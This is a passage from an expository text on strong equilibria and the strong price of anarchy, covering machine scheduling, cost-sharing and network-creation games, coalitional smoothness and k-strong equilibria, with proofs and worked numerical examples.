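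- A job adds at most $T$ to its best machine, because it adds at least as much to whichever machine it uses in the optimal assignment.
- If every job ran on its best machine, the loads would add up to at most $mT$. The optimal assignment has $m$ machines with loads of at most $T$, and no assignment has a lower total than the one that uses every job's best machine.

We order the machines in a strong equilibrium from busiest to least busy and start a set with the busiest one. As long as some job on a machine in the set has its best machine outside the set, we add the next machine in that order. When this process stops, every job on the machines in the set also has its best machine in the set.

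The loads of any two machines in the set differ by at most $(m-1)T$. Each time the set grew, some job in it had its best machine further down the line. The job's owner can't gain by moving it there, and the move would add at most $T$ to that machine's load, so the loads of the job's current and best machines differ by at most $T$. The last machine already in the set and the one that joined it lie between these two in the line, so their loads also differ by at most $T$. The set grew at most $m - 1$ times, so these differences add up to at most $(m-1)T$.

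So far, the argument works for any Nash equilibrium. The last step requires a coalition. Suppose every machine in the set had a load above $mT$. The owners of all the jobs on these machines could then agree to use their best machines. All of those are in the set, and no other jobs run there, so each machine would end up with at most $mT$. Every member of the coalition would gain, which is impossible in a strong equilibrium. Some machine in the set must therefore have a load of at most $mT$, and the busiest machine has at most

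$$mT + (m-1)T = (2m-1)T.$$

Fiat and colleagues reduced the bound to $m$ by having the coalition copy the optimal assignment instead of putting each job on its best machine. Let the loads be $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots \ge \ell_m$. The lowest load, $\ell_m$, is at most $T$, because otherwise all the owners would gain by switching to the optimal assignment.

Each load is also at most $T$ higher than the next one. Suppose instead that $\ell_i$ were greater than $\ell_{i+1} + T$, and that the owners of all the jobs on the $i$ busiest machines switched to the machines they use in the optimal assignment. Each of the $i$ busiest machines would then hold only jobs that the optimal assignment puts there, so its load would be at most $T$. Every other machine had a load of at most $\ell_{i+1}$, and the new jobs would add at most $T$. In both cases the load would be below $\ell_i$, so all of these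 owners would gain, which again is impossible. The lowest load is at most $T$, and each of the $m - 1$ steps up to the highest load adds at most $T$, so the highest load is at most $mT$.

### When one owner has no reason to move

The upper bound can't be made smaller, because Andelman and colleagues had already found a game in which the ratio is exactly $m$. In the version with four machines, each job adds the loads shown below. A dash means that the job can't run on that machine.

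| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job 1** | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| **Job 2** | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| **Job 3** | – | 1 | 3 | – |
| **Job 4** | – | – | 1 | 4 |

If each job runs on the machine with its own number, the loads are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If job 1 moves to machine 4 and each other job moves to the machine numbered one lower, every load becomes 1. The first assignment therefore has four times the optimal makespan.

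It is nevertheless a strong equilibrium. The owner of job 4 would like to use machine 3, but while job 3 is there, the load would be 4 again. Job 3 would have to leave, and its owner would agree only if job 2 left machine 2. The owner of job 2 would agree only if job 1 left machine 1. But the owner of job 1 already has the lowest load that job can have, and so would gain nothing by moving.

The bad assignment is stable only because Aumann's definition requires every member of a coalition to gain. The owner of job 1 would lose nothing by moving to machine 4, so it is odd to blame the loss on selfishness. If job 1 added 1.01 on machine 4 instead of 1, its owner would have a slight reason to refuse, and the ratio would still be about 3.96. But the other three owners would save 6 in total if job 1 moved, so they could compensate its owner for the extra 0.01, and a selfish owner would accept.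 The loss therefore also depends on the assumption that the owners can't pay each other.

### When a misplaced job costs more

Chen and colleagues studied two machines in a setting where each job has a favourite machine and adds $s$ times as much load on the other one. They found the exact value of both ratios for every $s$. The price of anarchy is

$$\frac{s^3+s^2+s+1}{s^2+s+1} = s + \frac{1}{s^2+s+1},$$

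which keeps growing as $s$ does. The strong price of anarchy is at most $1 + 1/s$, so it approaches 1.

| $s$ | Price of anarchy | Strong price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| **2** | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| **3** | 3.08 | 1.33 |
| **100** | 100.00 | 1.01 |

When $s$ is large, two owners whose jobs are both on the wrong machine can gain a great deal by swapping, so a very bad assignment can be stable only if they don't coordinate. When $s$ is 1, the machines are identical and coordination doesn't improve the worst case. The strong price of anarchy is highest when $s$ is about 1.618, where it is also about 1.618.

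### Machines that differ only in speed

Suppose one machine runs every job 1.6 times as fast as the other, and there are two jobs, of sizes 1.6 and 1. The optimal assignment puts the large job on the fast machine and the small job on the slow one, so each machine has a load of 1.

If the jobs are the other way round, the large job has a load of 1.6 and the small job has a load of 0.625. The owner of the large job gains nothing by moving alone, because the two jobs together would put a load of 1.625 on the fast machine. The owner of the small job won't agree to swap, because that would raise their load from 0.625 to 1. This is a strong equilibrium with a makespan 1.6 times the optimum. Selfishness is a natural explanation here, since one owner keeps an advantage of 0.375 that adds 0.6 to the other's load. But the owner of the large job could pay the other to swap and still gain, so this loss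 would also disappear if the owners could compensate each other.

For two machines that differ only in speed, the highest possible ratio is about 1.618 for both Nash and strong equilibria. The same example reaches this ratio when the speed ratio and the size of the large job both equal that number. *The price of anarchy on uniformly related machines revisited* (Epstein and van Stee, 2009) reports that the price of anarchy and the strong price of anarchy differ only when one machine is between 1.618 and 2.247 times as fast as the other.

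Both ratios can grow without limit as the number of machines increases, though very slowly. Fiat and colleagues describe a bad Nash equilibrium that Czumaj and Vöcking constructed. The machines are divided into groups, and each group has many more machines than the one before, each half as fast. In one version, the fastest machine has 12 jobs, each of which adds a load of 1. Each machine in the next group has 11 jobs of half the size, each machine in the group after that has 10 jobs of a quarter of the size, and so on down to a group of idle machines.

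An owner on the fastest machine who moved one group down would raise a load of 11 to 13, which is worse than staying at 12. The same holds for owners in the other groups. Yet if all the jobs moved one group down together, each could have its own machine, with a load of 2. The makespan in this Nash equilibrium is therefore at least six times the optimum, but the construction needs about 1.3 billion machines.

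A coalition can upset this equilibrium with an exchange between the fastest machine and the machines two groups down:

1. The 12 jobs on the fastest machine move to 12 different machines two groups down. Each adds 4 to a load of 10.
2. Three of the ten original jobs on each of those machines move to the fastest machine. This leaves a load of 11 on each of the 12 machines.
3. The fastest machine now has 36 small jobs, each of which adds a quarter, for a load of 9.

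The load falls from 12 to 11 for the owners of the 12 large jobs and from 10 to 9 for the owners of the 36 small ones.

Fiat and colleagues prevent such exchanges by adding more groups, so that several successive groups have the same load while their speeds keep falling. Where the load is lower by 2, the machines are so slow that a job from the higher-load group would not gain even by having one to itself. The assignment is then a strong equilibrium, but it needs far more machines to reach the same ratio.

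They also proved that no strong equilibrium does much worse than this. Coordination therefore improves the worst case by a factor that grows in proportion to $\log\log m$, where $m$ is the number of machines. This improvement is small, since $\log\log m$ (with natural logarithms) is only about 2.6 for a million machines and 3 for a billion.

Epstein and van Stee showed that these ratios grow because of the number of different speeds, and that adding machines alone does not make them grow indefinitely. If the machines have at most $p$ speeds, the price of anarchy is exactly $p + 1$ in the worst case. In a data centre with three speeds, for example, the makespan of a Nash equilibrium is at most four times the optimum, however many machines there are. They also deduced from Fiat and colleagues' construction that the strong price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to $p/\log p$, so coordination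 doesn't help much here either.

When one machine is fast and all the others are equally slow, the price of anarchy can be as high as 3. The highest strong price of anarchy is strictly lower than 3, but strictly higher than for identical machines.

### Identical machines

On identical machines, coordination doesn't improve the worst case. The earlier assignment of four jobs with loads of 4 and 2 is an example with two machines. Andelman and colleagues describe a similar assignment for any number of machines. With ten machines, it has ten jobs of size 1 and ten of size 0.1. The optimum puts one of each on every machine, for a makespan of 1.1.

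In the bad assignment, eight of the large jobs have a machine each, the other two share a machine, and all the small jobs run on the last one. The makespan is 2, about 1.82 times the optimum. Only the owners of the two large jobs that share a machine have a load above 1, and neither can gain by joining another large job. One of them could gain by moving to the last machine, but only if some of the small jobs left it. The owners of those small jobs would gain only if they found a load below 1 elsewhere, which requires a machine without a large job. No other machine would be free of large jobs unless both of the large jobs that share a machine left it. Both would then have to move to the last machine, where their load would still be at least 2. Therefore, no coalition can make all its members better off.

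For $m$ machines, the small jobs have size $1/m$ and the ratio is

$$\frac{2}{1 + 1/m} = \frac{2m}{m+1}.$$

No Nash equilibrium can be worse than this. Suppose the busiest machine has load $L$. If it has only one job, $L$ is optimal. Otherwise, its smallest job has size at most $L/2$. Since that job's owner can't gain by moving, every other machine must have load at least $L/2$. The total load is then at least $L + (m-1)L/2 = (m+1)L/2$. The optimal makespan is at least the average load, so $L$ is at most $2m/(m+1)$ times the optimum. The worst Nash equilibrium and the worst strong equilibrium therefore have the same ratio, which is always below 2.

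With two identical machines, every pure Nash equilibrium is strong. With three or more, coalitions can upset some Nash equilibria, but this need not reduce the highest makespan among those that remain. In the earlier game with jobs of sizes 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, a coalition can upset the assignment with loads of 10, 7 and 7. But if the two jobs of each size share a machine, the loads are 10, 8 and 6, and no coalition can upset that assignment. Its makespan is still 10, compared with an optimum of 8.

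These results apply only to pure strategies. Epstein and van Stee report that if owners may randomise, the price of anarchy on identical machines grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$ instead of staying below 2. As with the two owners who toss coins, the extra loss comes from jobs landing on the same machine by chance. Many of these games have no strong equilibrium once coalitions may randomise too, so the strong price of anarchy often can't be used to measure how much coordination would help.

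## Efficiency bounds for network games, and a general method for proving them

In fair cost sharing, where the users of a link split its price equally, coordination can improve the worst case enormously. With $n$ players, the worst Nash equilibrium can cost $n$ times the optimum. Epstein and colleagues proved that the worst strong equilibrium costs at most

$$H(n) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

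times the optimum. For a thousand players, this lowers the worst case from 1,000 to about 7.5. The proof relies on a simple fact: whatever joint deviation a coalition considers, at least one member would not gain from it. The same fact leads to bounds for many other games.

### The harmonic bound

Let $T$ be the cost of the optimal network in a game with four players, and suppose the players are in a strong equilibrium. If all four switched to their routes in the optimal network, at least one would not gain, and we call this person player 1. If the other three switched while player 1 kept the equilibrium route, at least one of them would not gain, and we call this person player 2. We find player 3 among the remaining two in the same way. Player 4 is the one left, who would not gain by switching alone.

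Each player's cost in the strong equilibrium is therefore at most what they would pay after the switch that they would refuse. To limit that amount, we can ignore the players who stay behind, because they can only lower the others' costs by sharing some of their links. If all four players use the same links in the optimal network, player 1 would pay $T/4$, player 2 at most $T/3$, player 3 at most $T/2$ and player 4 at most $T$. Their total cost in the strong equilibrium is then at most

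$$\frac{T}{4} + \frac{T}{3} + \frac{T}{2} + T = \frac{25}{12}\,T \approx 2.08\,T.$$

A link in the optimal network adds less to this total if only some of the players use it. For example, a link of price $p$ with two users adds $p/2$ for one of them and $p$ for the other, or $1.5p$ in all. A link with $x$ users adds $p\,H(x)$, which is at most $p\,H(n)$, so the whole network adds at most $H(n)$ times its cost.

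The earlier game with private links and a shared route costing 1.01 shows that the bound can't be lowered. With four players, the private links cost 25/12 in total. If $j$ players switched together to the shared route, each would pay at least $1.01/j$, but at least one of them already pays $1/j$ or less. Staying on the private links is therefore a strong equilibrium, and it costs about 2.06 times the optimum.

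Anshelevich and colleagues showed that $H(n)$ is also the highest possible price of stability. In an individual game, however, the worst strong equilibrium may cost much more than the best Nash equilibrium.

The proof requires only that a player's share never rises when others join a link. Epstein and colleagues therefore extend the bound to links whose price increases with the number of users, as long as each additional user adds no more to the price than the one before. For instance, a cable might cost 10 for one user and 12 for two.

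If all players have the same start and destination, every strong equilibrium is optimal. Let $c$ be the price of the cheapest path. If all $n$ players switched to that path, each would pay $c/n$. In a strong equilibrium, at least one player would not gain from this switch, so that player already pays at most $c/n$. As before, nobody can pay less than $c/n$, and a player can pay exactly $c/n$ only by sharing an entire path of price $c$ with everyone else. So all the players already use the same path of price $c$.

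Strong equilibria are also optimal if the players share a starting point, even if their destinations differ, and can divide the price of each link however they like. Epstein and colleagues show that whenever the players pay more than the cost of the optimal network, some coalition can buy part of that network for less than its members pay now and divide the savings so that they all gain.

### Coalitional smoothness

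Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues turned the argument about players who would not gain into a general method in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2018; conference version *Strong price of anarchy, utility games and coalitional dynamics*, 2014). They state it mainly for games with non-negative payoffs, where social welfare $W(s)$ is the sum of the payoffs.

Let $s$ be the current profile and $s^*$ a profile the players might switch to, such as the optimum. With the players numbered from 1 to $n$ in some order, let $s^{(i)}$ be the profile in which players $i$ through $n$ have switched to their strategies in $s^*$ and the others still play $s$. Thus $s^{(1)} = s^*$, and in $s^{(n)}$ only player $n$ has switched.

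A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-coalitionally smooth if there is a profile $s^*$ such that, for every profile $s$ and every order of the players,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\bigl(s^{(i)}\bigr) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W_{\text{opt}} - \mu\, W(s),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $W_{\text{opt}}$ is the highest possible welfare. Both parameters are non-negative. The parameter $\lambda$ is the fraction of the optimal welfare that the payoffs on the left must reach, and $\mu$ determines how much less is enough when current welfare is already high. If $\mu$ is 0, the payoffs must add up to the fraction $\lambda$ of the optimum whatever the players are doing now. If both parameters are 1, they need only add up to the difference between optimal and current welfare.

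In a coalitionally smooth game, every strong equilibrium has at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare. To prove this, we order the players as in the cost-sharing argument, so that player $i$ would not gain if player $i$ and all later players switched together. This means that $u_i(s) \ge u_i(s^{(i)})$ for every player. Adding up these inequalities gives

$$W(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\bigl(s^{(i)}\bigr) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W_{\text{opt}} - \mu\, W(s),$$

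and moving the last term to the left gives the bound. The definition has to cover every order because nobody knows in advance which players will refuse to switch.

For costs, the corresponding sum must be at most $\lambda$ times the optimal cost plus $\mu$ times the current cost. If $\mu$ is below 1, a strong equilibrium then costs at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum. Fair cost sharing has $\lambda = H(n)$ and $\mu = 0$, which gives the harmonic bound.

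The method adapts Tim Roughgarden's earlier smoothness framework for Nash equilibria, in which each player considers switching while the others stay put. That framework is of little use when switching benefits a player only if others switch too.

### When players earn what they contribute

Coalitional smoothness follows from two conditions that are often easy to check. The first is that players can stay out of the game, and that a player who enters never lowers total welfare. The second is that each player earns at least their marginal contribution, the amount by which welfare would fall if they left. Bachrach and colleagues show that every strong equilibrium of a game that meets both conditions reaches at least half of the optimal welfare.

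When player $i$ switches to $s^*$ after all the later players have done so, welfare changes from $W(s^{(i+1)})$ to $W(s^{(i)})$. Player $i$'s marginal contribution after the switch is at least this change, because welfare without player $i$ can't be higher than it was when player $i$ took part with the old strategy. Player $i$ therefore earns at least

$$W\bigl(s^{(i)}\bigr) - W\bigl(s^{(i+1)}\bigr).$$

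When we add these differences for all players, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $W(s^*) - W(s)$. Both parameters are therefore 1, and the bound is 1/2.

Nash equilibria can be much worse under the same conditions. Suppose ten sellers choose between an old market and a new one. Buyers would spend 1 in total at the old market, however many sellers are there, or 1 per seller at the new one. All the buyers go to the market where they would spend more, or to the old one if tied. The sellers at that market divide the money equally.

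If all ten sellers are at the old market, each earns 0.1. A seller who moves alone earns nothing, because the buyers stay where they are. Everyone staying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a welfare of 1, compared with 10 if everyone moves. With $n$ sellers, the price of anarchy is $n$. But two sellers who move together earn 1 each, and the only strong equilibrium has everyone at the new market.

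The guarantee of one half can't be improved. Suppose two salespeople can serve a customer worth 1, and the first could instead serve another customer worth 0.99. If both serve the first customer, the first salesperson gets the whole commission. Either could serve that customer alone, so neither contributes anything extra and the condition on earnings holds. The first salesperson has no reason to move, and the second has no alternative. Welfare is 1 in this strong equilibrium and 1.99 in the optimum.

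Marginal contributions can also add up to more than there is to share. Suppose a programmer and a designer can together make an app worth 100, but neither can make it alone. Each has a marginal contribution of 100, but there is only 100 to share. If they split it equally, each gets half of their marginal contribution.

Bachrach and colleagues extend the result to players who always earn at least a fraction $\gamma$ of their marginal contribution. Both parameters are then $\gamma$, and strong equilibria reach at least $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the optimum. For projects that combine $g$ skills, this is $1/(g+1)$ of the optimum, or a third with two skills, if returns within each skill diminish and people are rewarded in proportion to their contributions. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee, since the programmer and the designer may both be working on trivial projects, and neither gains by switching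 to the app alone.

Adrian Vetta had shown earlier that Nash equilibria reach half of the optimum if contributions diminish across all players, meaning that a player never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Coordination therefore matters most for the guarantee when players make one another more productive.

### Strong equilibria in potential games

Suppose that the potential $\Phi$ of a potential game is always between $\lambda$ and $\mu$ times the social welfare:

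$$\lambda\, W(s) \le \Phi(s) \le \mu\, W(s).$$

The profile with the highest potential is a Nash equilibrium and has at least $\lambda/\mu$ of the optimal welfare. Analyzing this profile is the usual way to bound the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium. Bachrach and colleagues show that, with non-negative payoffs, every strong equilibrium has at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare.

The proof again has the players switch one at a time, starting with the last. Player $i$'s switch changes their payoff by the same amount as the potential. Since payoffs are never negative, their payoff after switching is at least the change in the potential. These changes add up to $\Phi(s^*) - \Phi(s)$, which is at least $\lambda W_{\text{opt}} - \mu W(s)$ if $s^*$ is the optimum.

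The two guarantees, which Bachrach and colleagues describe as close, are close only when $\mu$ is large. In their example, players divide their effort among friendships, and two friends share the value of their friendship equally. A player who shifts effort therefore gets half of any change in total value, so the potential is half the welfare and both parameters are 1/2. The best Nash equilibrium is optimal, but the guarantee for strong equilibria is only a third of the optimum. This guarantee rises to a half if extra effort never makes a friendship less valuable, because the proof can then ignore the players who do not deviate, as in cost sharing.

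An example with four players in a line, adapted from Bachrach and colleagues, illustrates both the benefits and the limits of coordination. A is friends with B, B with C, and C with D. A and D each have only one friend and always put all their effort into that friendship. The friendship between A and B is worth 1 if B also puts all their effort into it, and the one between C and D is worth 1 if C does. The friendship between B and C is worth 100, but only if both put all their effort into it.

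If B chooses A and C chooses D, everyone gets 0.5 and the total is 2. Neither B nor C gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with 2% of the optimal welfare. If B and C choose each other, they get 50 each. This is the only strong equilibrium, and it is optimal.

Now suppose the friendship between B and C is worth only 1.02. They still gain by choosing each other, since each gets 0.51 instead of 0.5. But A and D are left with nothing, and the total falls from 2 to 1.02. The only strong equilibrium has 51% of the optimal welfare, although the optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Lowering 1.02 towards 1 brings that share as close to a half as we like, so the guarantee of a half for such friendships is the best possible.

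### Correlated play

The bounds also apply to strong coarse correlated equilibria. In a correlated strategy, a trusted party draws a strategy profile at random and tells each player their part. The correlated strategy is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium if no coalition can commit, before the draw, to a joint strategy, random or not, that would raise every member's expected payoff.

Bachrach and colleagues show that such an equilibrium has expected welfare at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the optimum. We can order the players as before, but now each player refuses to switch because their expected payoff would not rise. The smoothness condition holds for every profile that might be drawn, so it also holds on average. The argument works because the definition uses the same $s^*$ for every current profile, so a coalition can commit to it without knowing the draw.

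The same guarantee applies to Diego Moreno and John Wooders's strong correlated equilibrium, in which coalition members can share their instructions before choosing how to deviate. Sharing gives them more possible deviations, so fewer correlated strategies are stable.

Neither kind of equilibrium exists in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sometimes told to cooperate would rather commit to defecting, and if both players are always told to defect, they would rather commit to cooperating together. Simple learning rules let each player do about as well in the long run as any fixed strategy would have done. No rule can ensure the same for coalitions in every game, because play would then approach one of these equilibria, and some games have none.

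### Networks that the players build

In the network-building game, players pay $\alpha$ for each link they buy and also want short distances to everyone else. This game requires a separate argument. Andelman and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is at least 2, every strong equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum. The price of anarchy, by contrast, is at least 3 in the worst case.

The proof uses an earlier result about Nash equilibria. If any one player's distances add up to $D$, the whole network costs at most

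$$(n-1)(2\alpha + n - 1 + D).$$

One well-connected player is therefore enough to limit the total cost. Andelman and colleagues show that, in a strong equilibrium, the distances from some player who buys a link to all the other players add up to at most $3n - 5$.

If instead every buyer's distances add up to more than that, the buyers could rebuild the network together. They choose a player who has bought no links as the centre, and each buyer links to that player. The old network was connected, so the players had bought at least $n - 1$ links. The new network needs only $n - 1$, so the buyers can use their remaining links to connect everyone else without anyone buying more than before.

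Each buyer is now one step from the centre, two from the other buyers and at most three from everyone else, so each buyer's distances add up to at most $3n - 5$. (If every player had bought a link, they could choose any player as the centre, and the distances would be shorter.) All the buyers would gain, which is impossible in a strong equilibrium.

With $D = 3n - 5$, the network costs at most $2(n-1)(\alpha + 2n - 3)$. The optimal network is a star, which costs $(n-1)(\alpha + 2n - 2)$, so the ratio is below 2. The coalition may have to include all $n$ players, so the proof does not show what smaller coalitions could achieve.

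A line of four players shows that a strong equilibrium need not be optimal. The two middle players buy all three links, at a price of 3 each, and the end players buy nothing. Each end player's distances to the others sum to 6, and each middle player's sum to 4, so the total cost is 29. A star would cost 27. The end players won't join a coalition because a single link would cost them 3, the most they could save in distance. The middle players can't both get one step from everyone else without buying more links.

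Janus and de Keijzer (2017), in *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games*, found larger trees whose ratio approaches 1.5, so the worst case is between 1.5 and 2. For Nash equilibria, they report that it was still unknown whether the ratio had a constant upper bound across all link prices and numbers of players. They also showed that at a link price of exactly 1, the strong price of anarchy is $1 + 2/(3n)$ for $n \ge 5$ players, which is about 1.07 for ten players.

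### Bottlenecks

In bottleneck games, players care only about the slowest link they use. In *The Strong Price of Anarchy of Linear Bottleneck Congestion Games*, de Keijzer, Schäfer and Telelis study versions in which each player has a weight and a link's delay is proportional to the total weight of its users. The social cost is the longest delay on any link.

With $m$ links, the highest price of anarchy is between $m$ and $2m - 1$, and the highest strong price of anarchy is between $m - 1$ and $m$. Coordination can therefore reduce the worst-case ratio by little more than half.

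The proof of the upper bound of $m$ again relies on a player who would not gain from a joint deviation. Let $T$ be the optimal social cost, and suppose that some link in a strong equilibrium has a delay of $5T$. If all the players with delays of at least $5T$ switched to their optimal routes together, they would add at most $T$ to the delay on any link. At least one of them would not gain, so the other players must already cause a delay of at least $4T$ on some link. These other players have delays below $5T$, so that link's delay is between $4T$ and $5T$.

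Repeating the argument with all the players whose delays are at least $4T$ gives a link with a delay between $3T$ and $4T$, and so on down to one between $T$ and $2T$. The network must therefore have at least five links.

Coordination helps much more when all players have the same possible routes and all links are equally fast. Suppose there are ten players and ten such links, and each player has a weight of 1 and can use any set of the links. If everyone uses all ten links, every link has a delay of 10. A player who used fewer links would still share each of them with nine others, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The optimum has one player on each link, with a delay of 1. But two players can reduce their delays to 9 if each keeps only one link and they choose different links.

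In these symmetric games, a strong equilibrium has at most twice the optimal delay $T$. At least one player must have a delay of at most $T$, because otherwise everyone would gain by switching to the optimum. Any other player could switch to that player's route, and their weight would add at most $T$ to its delay, so no player's delay is above $2T$. De Keijzer and colleagues prove the same bound when the links differ in speed but the players all have the same weight.

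The delay can be twice the optimum. Suppose three players travel from S to T. They can take a direct link, go through A, go through B, or go through A and then B. In the optimum, one player takes each of the first three routes, and nobody shares a link. But if one player goes through A and then B, that route shares a link with the route through A alone and another with the route through B alone. The other two players may then both take the direct link, with a delay of 2. The first player has no reason to move, and the others can't do better unless the first player moves.

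Unnecessary detours can do more damage when players have different options. In another example from de Keijzer and colleagues, ten players and ten equally fast links are divided into four groups. Each player can use either one link from their own group or every link in the next group.

| Group | Links in its own set | In the optimum, each player uses | In the strong equilibrium, each player uses | Delay in the strong equilibrium |
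|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 player** | 1 | The link in their own set | Both links in the second set | 1 |
| **2 players** | 2 | A separate link in their own set | All 3 links in the third set | 2 |
| **3 players** | 3 | A separate link in their own set | All 4 links in the fourth set | 3 |
| **4 players** | 4 | A separate link in their own set | The only link in the first set | 4 |

The player in the first group already has the lowest possible delay. Each player in the second group would share a link with that player if they returned to their own set, for a delay of 2, so they don't gain either. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth groups. The longest delay is four times the optimum, which is the worst possible ratio for ten equally fast links. With $m$ such links, the ratio is at most

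$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{2m + \tfrac{1}{4}}.$$

All these bounds require delays that don't grow too quickly. Suppose a truck takes an hour on a road when alone, but two trucks jam it and take 100 hours. The first driver can use this road or another that takes an hour, and the second can use this road or one that takes 100 hours. If the first driver takes the shared road, the second has to spend 100 hours on either road. The first driver gains nothing by moving, so this is a strong equilibrium with 100 times the optimal delay. A worse jam and a slower alternative for the second driver can make the ratio as high as we like.

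### Where the method gives nothing

The harmonic bound fails if links have limited capacity, even if the players still split each link's cost equally. Suppose two players travel from S to T, and each link can carry only one of them. The links from S to A, from A to B and from B to T cost 1 each. The links from S to B and from A to T cost 3 each, and a direct link from S to T costs 100.

In the optimum, one player goes through A and the other through B, at a cost of 4 each. But if one player goes from S to A to B to T at a cost of 3, the only route left is the direct link, which costs the other player 100. The first player already has the lowest possible cost, and the second can't switch alone, so this is a strong equilibrium. Its total cost is about 13 times the optimum, and raising the cost of the direct link would increase the ratio. Without capacity limits, the harmonic bound for two players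 would be 1.5.

The proof of that bound ignores the players who stay behind, because they can only lower the cost of a switch. Here, the first player blocks the switch by staying. A payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade this player to go through A alone, but strong equilibrium doesn't allow such payments.

Feldman and Geri show in *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?* that when capacities are limited and all players have the same start and destination, the bound depends on the shape of the network. The harmonic bound still holds on extension-parallel networks and on networks that join several sets of parallel paths end to end. On series-parallel networks, a strong equilibrium can cost $n$ times the optimum, which is as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium. On general networks, the strong price of anarchy is unbounded even with two players, and so is the ratio of the best strong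 equilibrium's cost to the optimum.

Coalitional smoothness also gives no useful guarantee when the players who can prevent an improvement have little stake in it. In the earlier example, one player chooses between payoffs of 3 for itself and 0 for the other player, and payoffs of 2 and 10. If we change the 10 to 1,000, the first outcome is still a strong equilibrium, but it achieves only 0.3% of the optimal welfare. Switching to the second outcome would raise total welfare by 999 but reduce the chooser's own payoff by 1. Since we can make the other player's payoff as large as we like, no fixed positive guarantee holds for all games of this kind.

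## Limiting the size of coalitions or the gain that counts

Strong equilibrium is hard to satisfy because it requires that no coalition of any size can deviate in a way that gives every member even a small gain. The simplest ways to relax it are to ignore large coalitions or small gains. Another way is to let only certain groups deviate.

### Small coalitions

A k-strong equilibrium is a profile from which no coalition of at most $k$ players can deviate so that every member strictly gains. It is a Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$ and a strong equilibrium when $k$ equals the number of players. Raising $k$ only adds coalitions to check, so the set of k-strong equilibria shrinks or stays the same.

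Andelman and colleagues define the k-strong price of anarchy as the social cost of the worst k-strong equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. As long as k-strong equilibria exist, this ratio can't rise with $k$.

Small coalitions are more plausible because they need less communication. Two players need only one conversation, while a coalition of nine has to agree on nine simultaneous changes, and one refusal may ruin the plan. Size is a crude measure of how hard it is to coordinate, though, since nine colleagues may find it easier than two strangers.

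The effect of limiting coalition size varies widely between games. In the two-link game, allowing pairs to deviate lowers the ratio from 9.9 to 1. In the scheduling example where 50 jobs are shifted in a circle, even allowing coalitions of 49 does not lower it.

### Existence is still not guaranteed

The prisoner's dilemma and the partner game have no 2-strong equilibrium, because in every profile some single player or pair can gain by deviating. Limiting coalition size helps only if coalitions above the limit cause the instability.

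In the network-building game with link prices between 1 and 2, a star is 2-strong, but with six or more players no network is 3-strong. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) finds a similar threshold in games where each player chooses from a personal list of options and earns 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice, as when friends choose a messaging app. These games always have a 2-strong equilibrium but may not have a 3-strong one.

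If some friendships matter more than others, even a 2-strong equilibrium may not exist. Rahn and Schäfer (2015) prove in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* that deciding whether a $k$-strong equilibrium exists in this case is NP-complete for every fixed $k \ge 2$.

A size limit can also make it harder to check a given profile. With no limit, we can find out whether any coalition would switch to a certain app by supposing that everyone who can use it does, then repeatedly sending back anyone who doesn't gain. Any players left at the end form a coalition that gains. But if only coalitions of up to $k$ players count, this group may be too large, and finding a smaller one can be as hard as finding $k$ people who all know one another. Rahn and Schäfer show that checking is easy for a fixed $k$ or with no limit, but co-NP-complete if $k$ can vary with the problem.

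In the game where transmitters choose channels, every optimal assignment is a 7-strong equilibrium if all conflicts count equally, so such an equilibrium always exists. Gogoi notes that if conflicts have different weights, an optimal assignment is always 3-strong but may not be 4-strong.

### How large must coalitions be?

Job scheduling games always have k-strong equilibria in pure strategies, so we can compare the ratios for every $k$. On $m$ unrelated machines, the k-strong price of anarchy has no upper limit if $k$ is less than $m$, as the shifted jobs show. For larger $k$ and $n$ jobs, Fiat and colleagues proved that its highest value lies between

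$$\frac{(m-1)(n-m+1)}{k-m+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2m(n-m+1)}{k-m+2}.$$

The two bounds always differ by less than a constant factor. The following table gives their values for 10 machines and 1,000 jobs, except in the last row, which gives the known exact value.

| Largest coalition | Worst makespan relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| **9** | No upper limit |
| **10** | Between 8,919 and 9,910 |
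| **100** | Between 98 and 215 |
| **500** | Between 18 and 40 |
| **1,000** | 10 |

An example with two machines, based on Fiat and colleagues' construction, shows why the number of jobs matters. One large job adds a load of 1 to the first machine or 10 to the second. A hundred small jobs each add 0.1 to the first machine or 0.01 to the second. The optimum puts the large job on the first machine and the small ones on the second, so both loads are 1. If the jobs swap machines, both loads are 10.

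The owners of the small jobs gain by leaving the first machine only if the large job makes room for them. The large job's owner gains by moving to the first machine only if at least 11 small jobs leave it, because otherwise the load there would be 10 or more. A coalition therefore needs at least 12 members, so the bad assignment is an 11-strong equilibrium. With 1,000 small jobs that add up to the same loads, a coalition would need at least 102 members.

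The proof of the upper bound relies on the same difficulty. On each busy machine, we find the fewest jobs that would have to leave to make room for the jobs that the optimum puts there. There must be more than $k$ of these jobs in total, because otherwise their owners could all move to their optimal machines and gain. Each job therefore contributes little to the load, and since there are only $n$ jobs, the load can't be very high.

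Coordination games follow a similar pattern. Rahn and Schäfer study a general version in which neighbours receive equal payoffs from each other and players may also have preferences of their own. The optimal welfare is at most

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{k-1}$$

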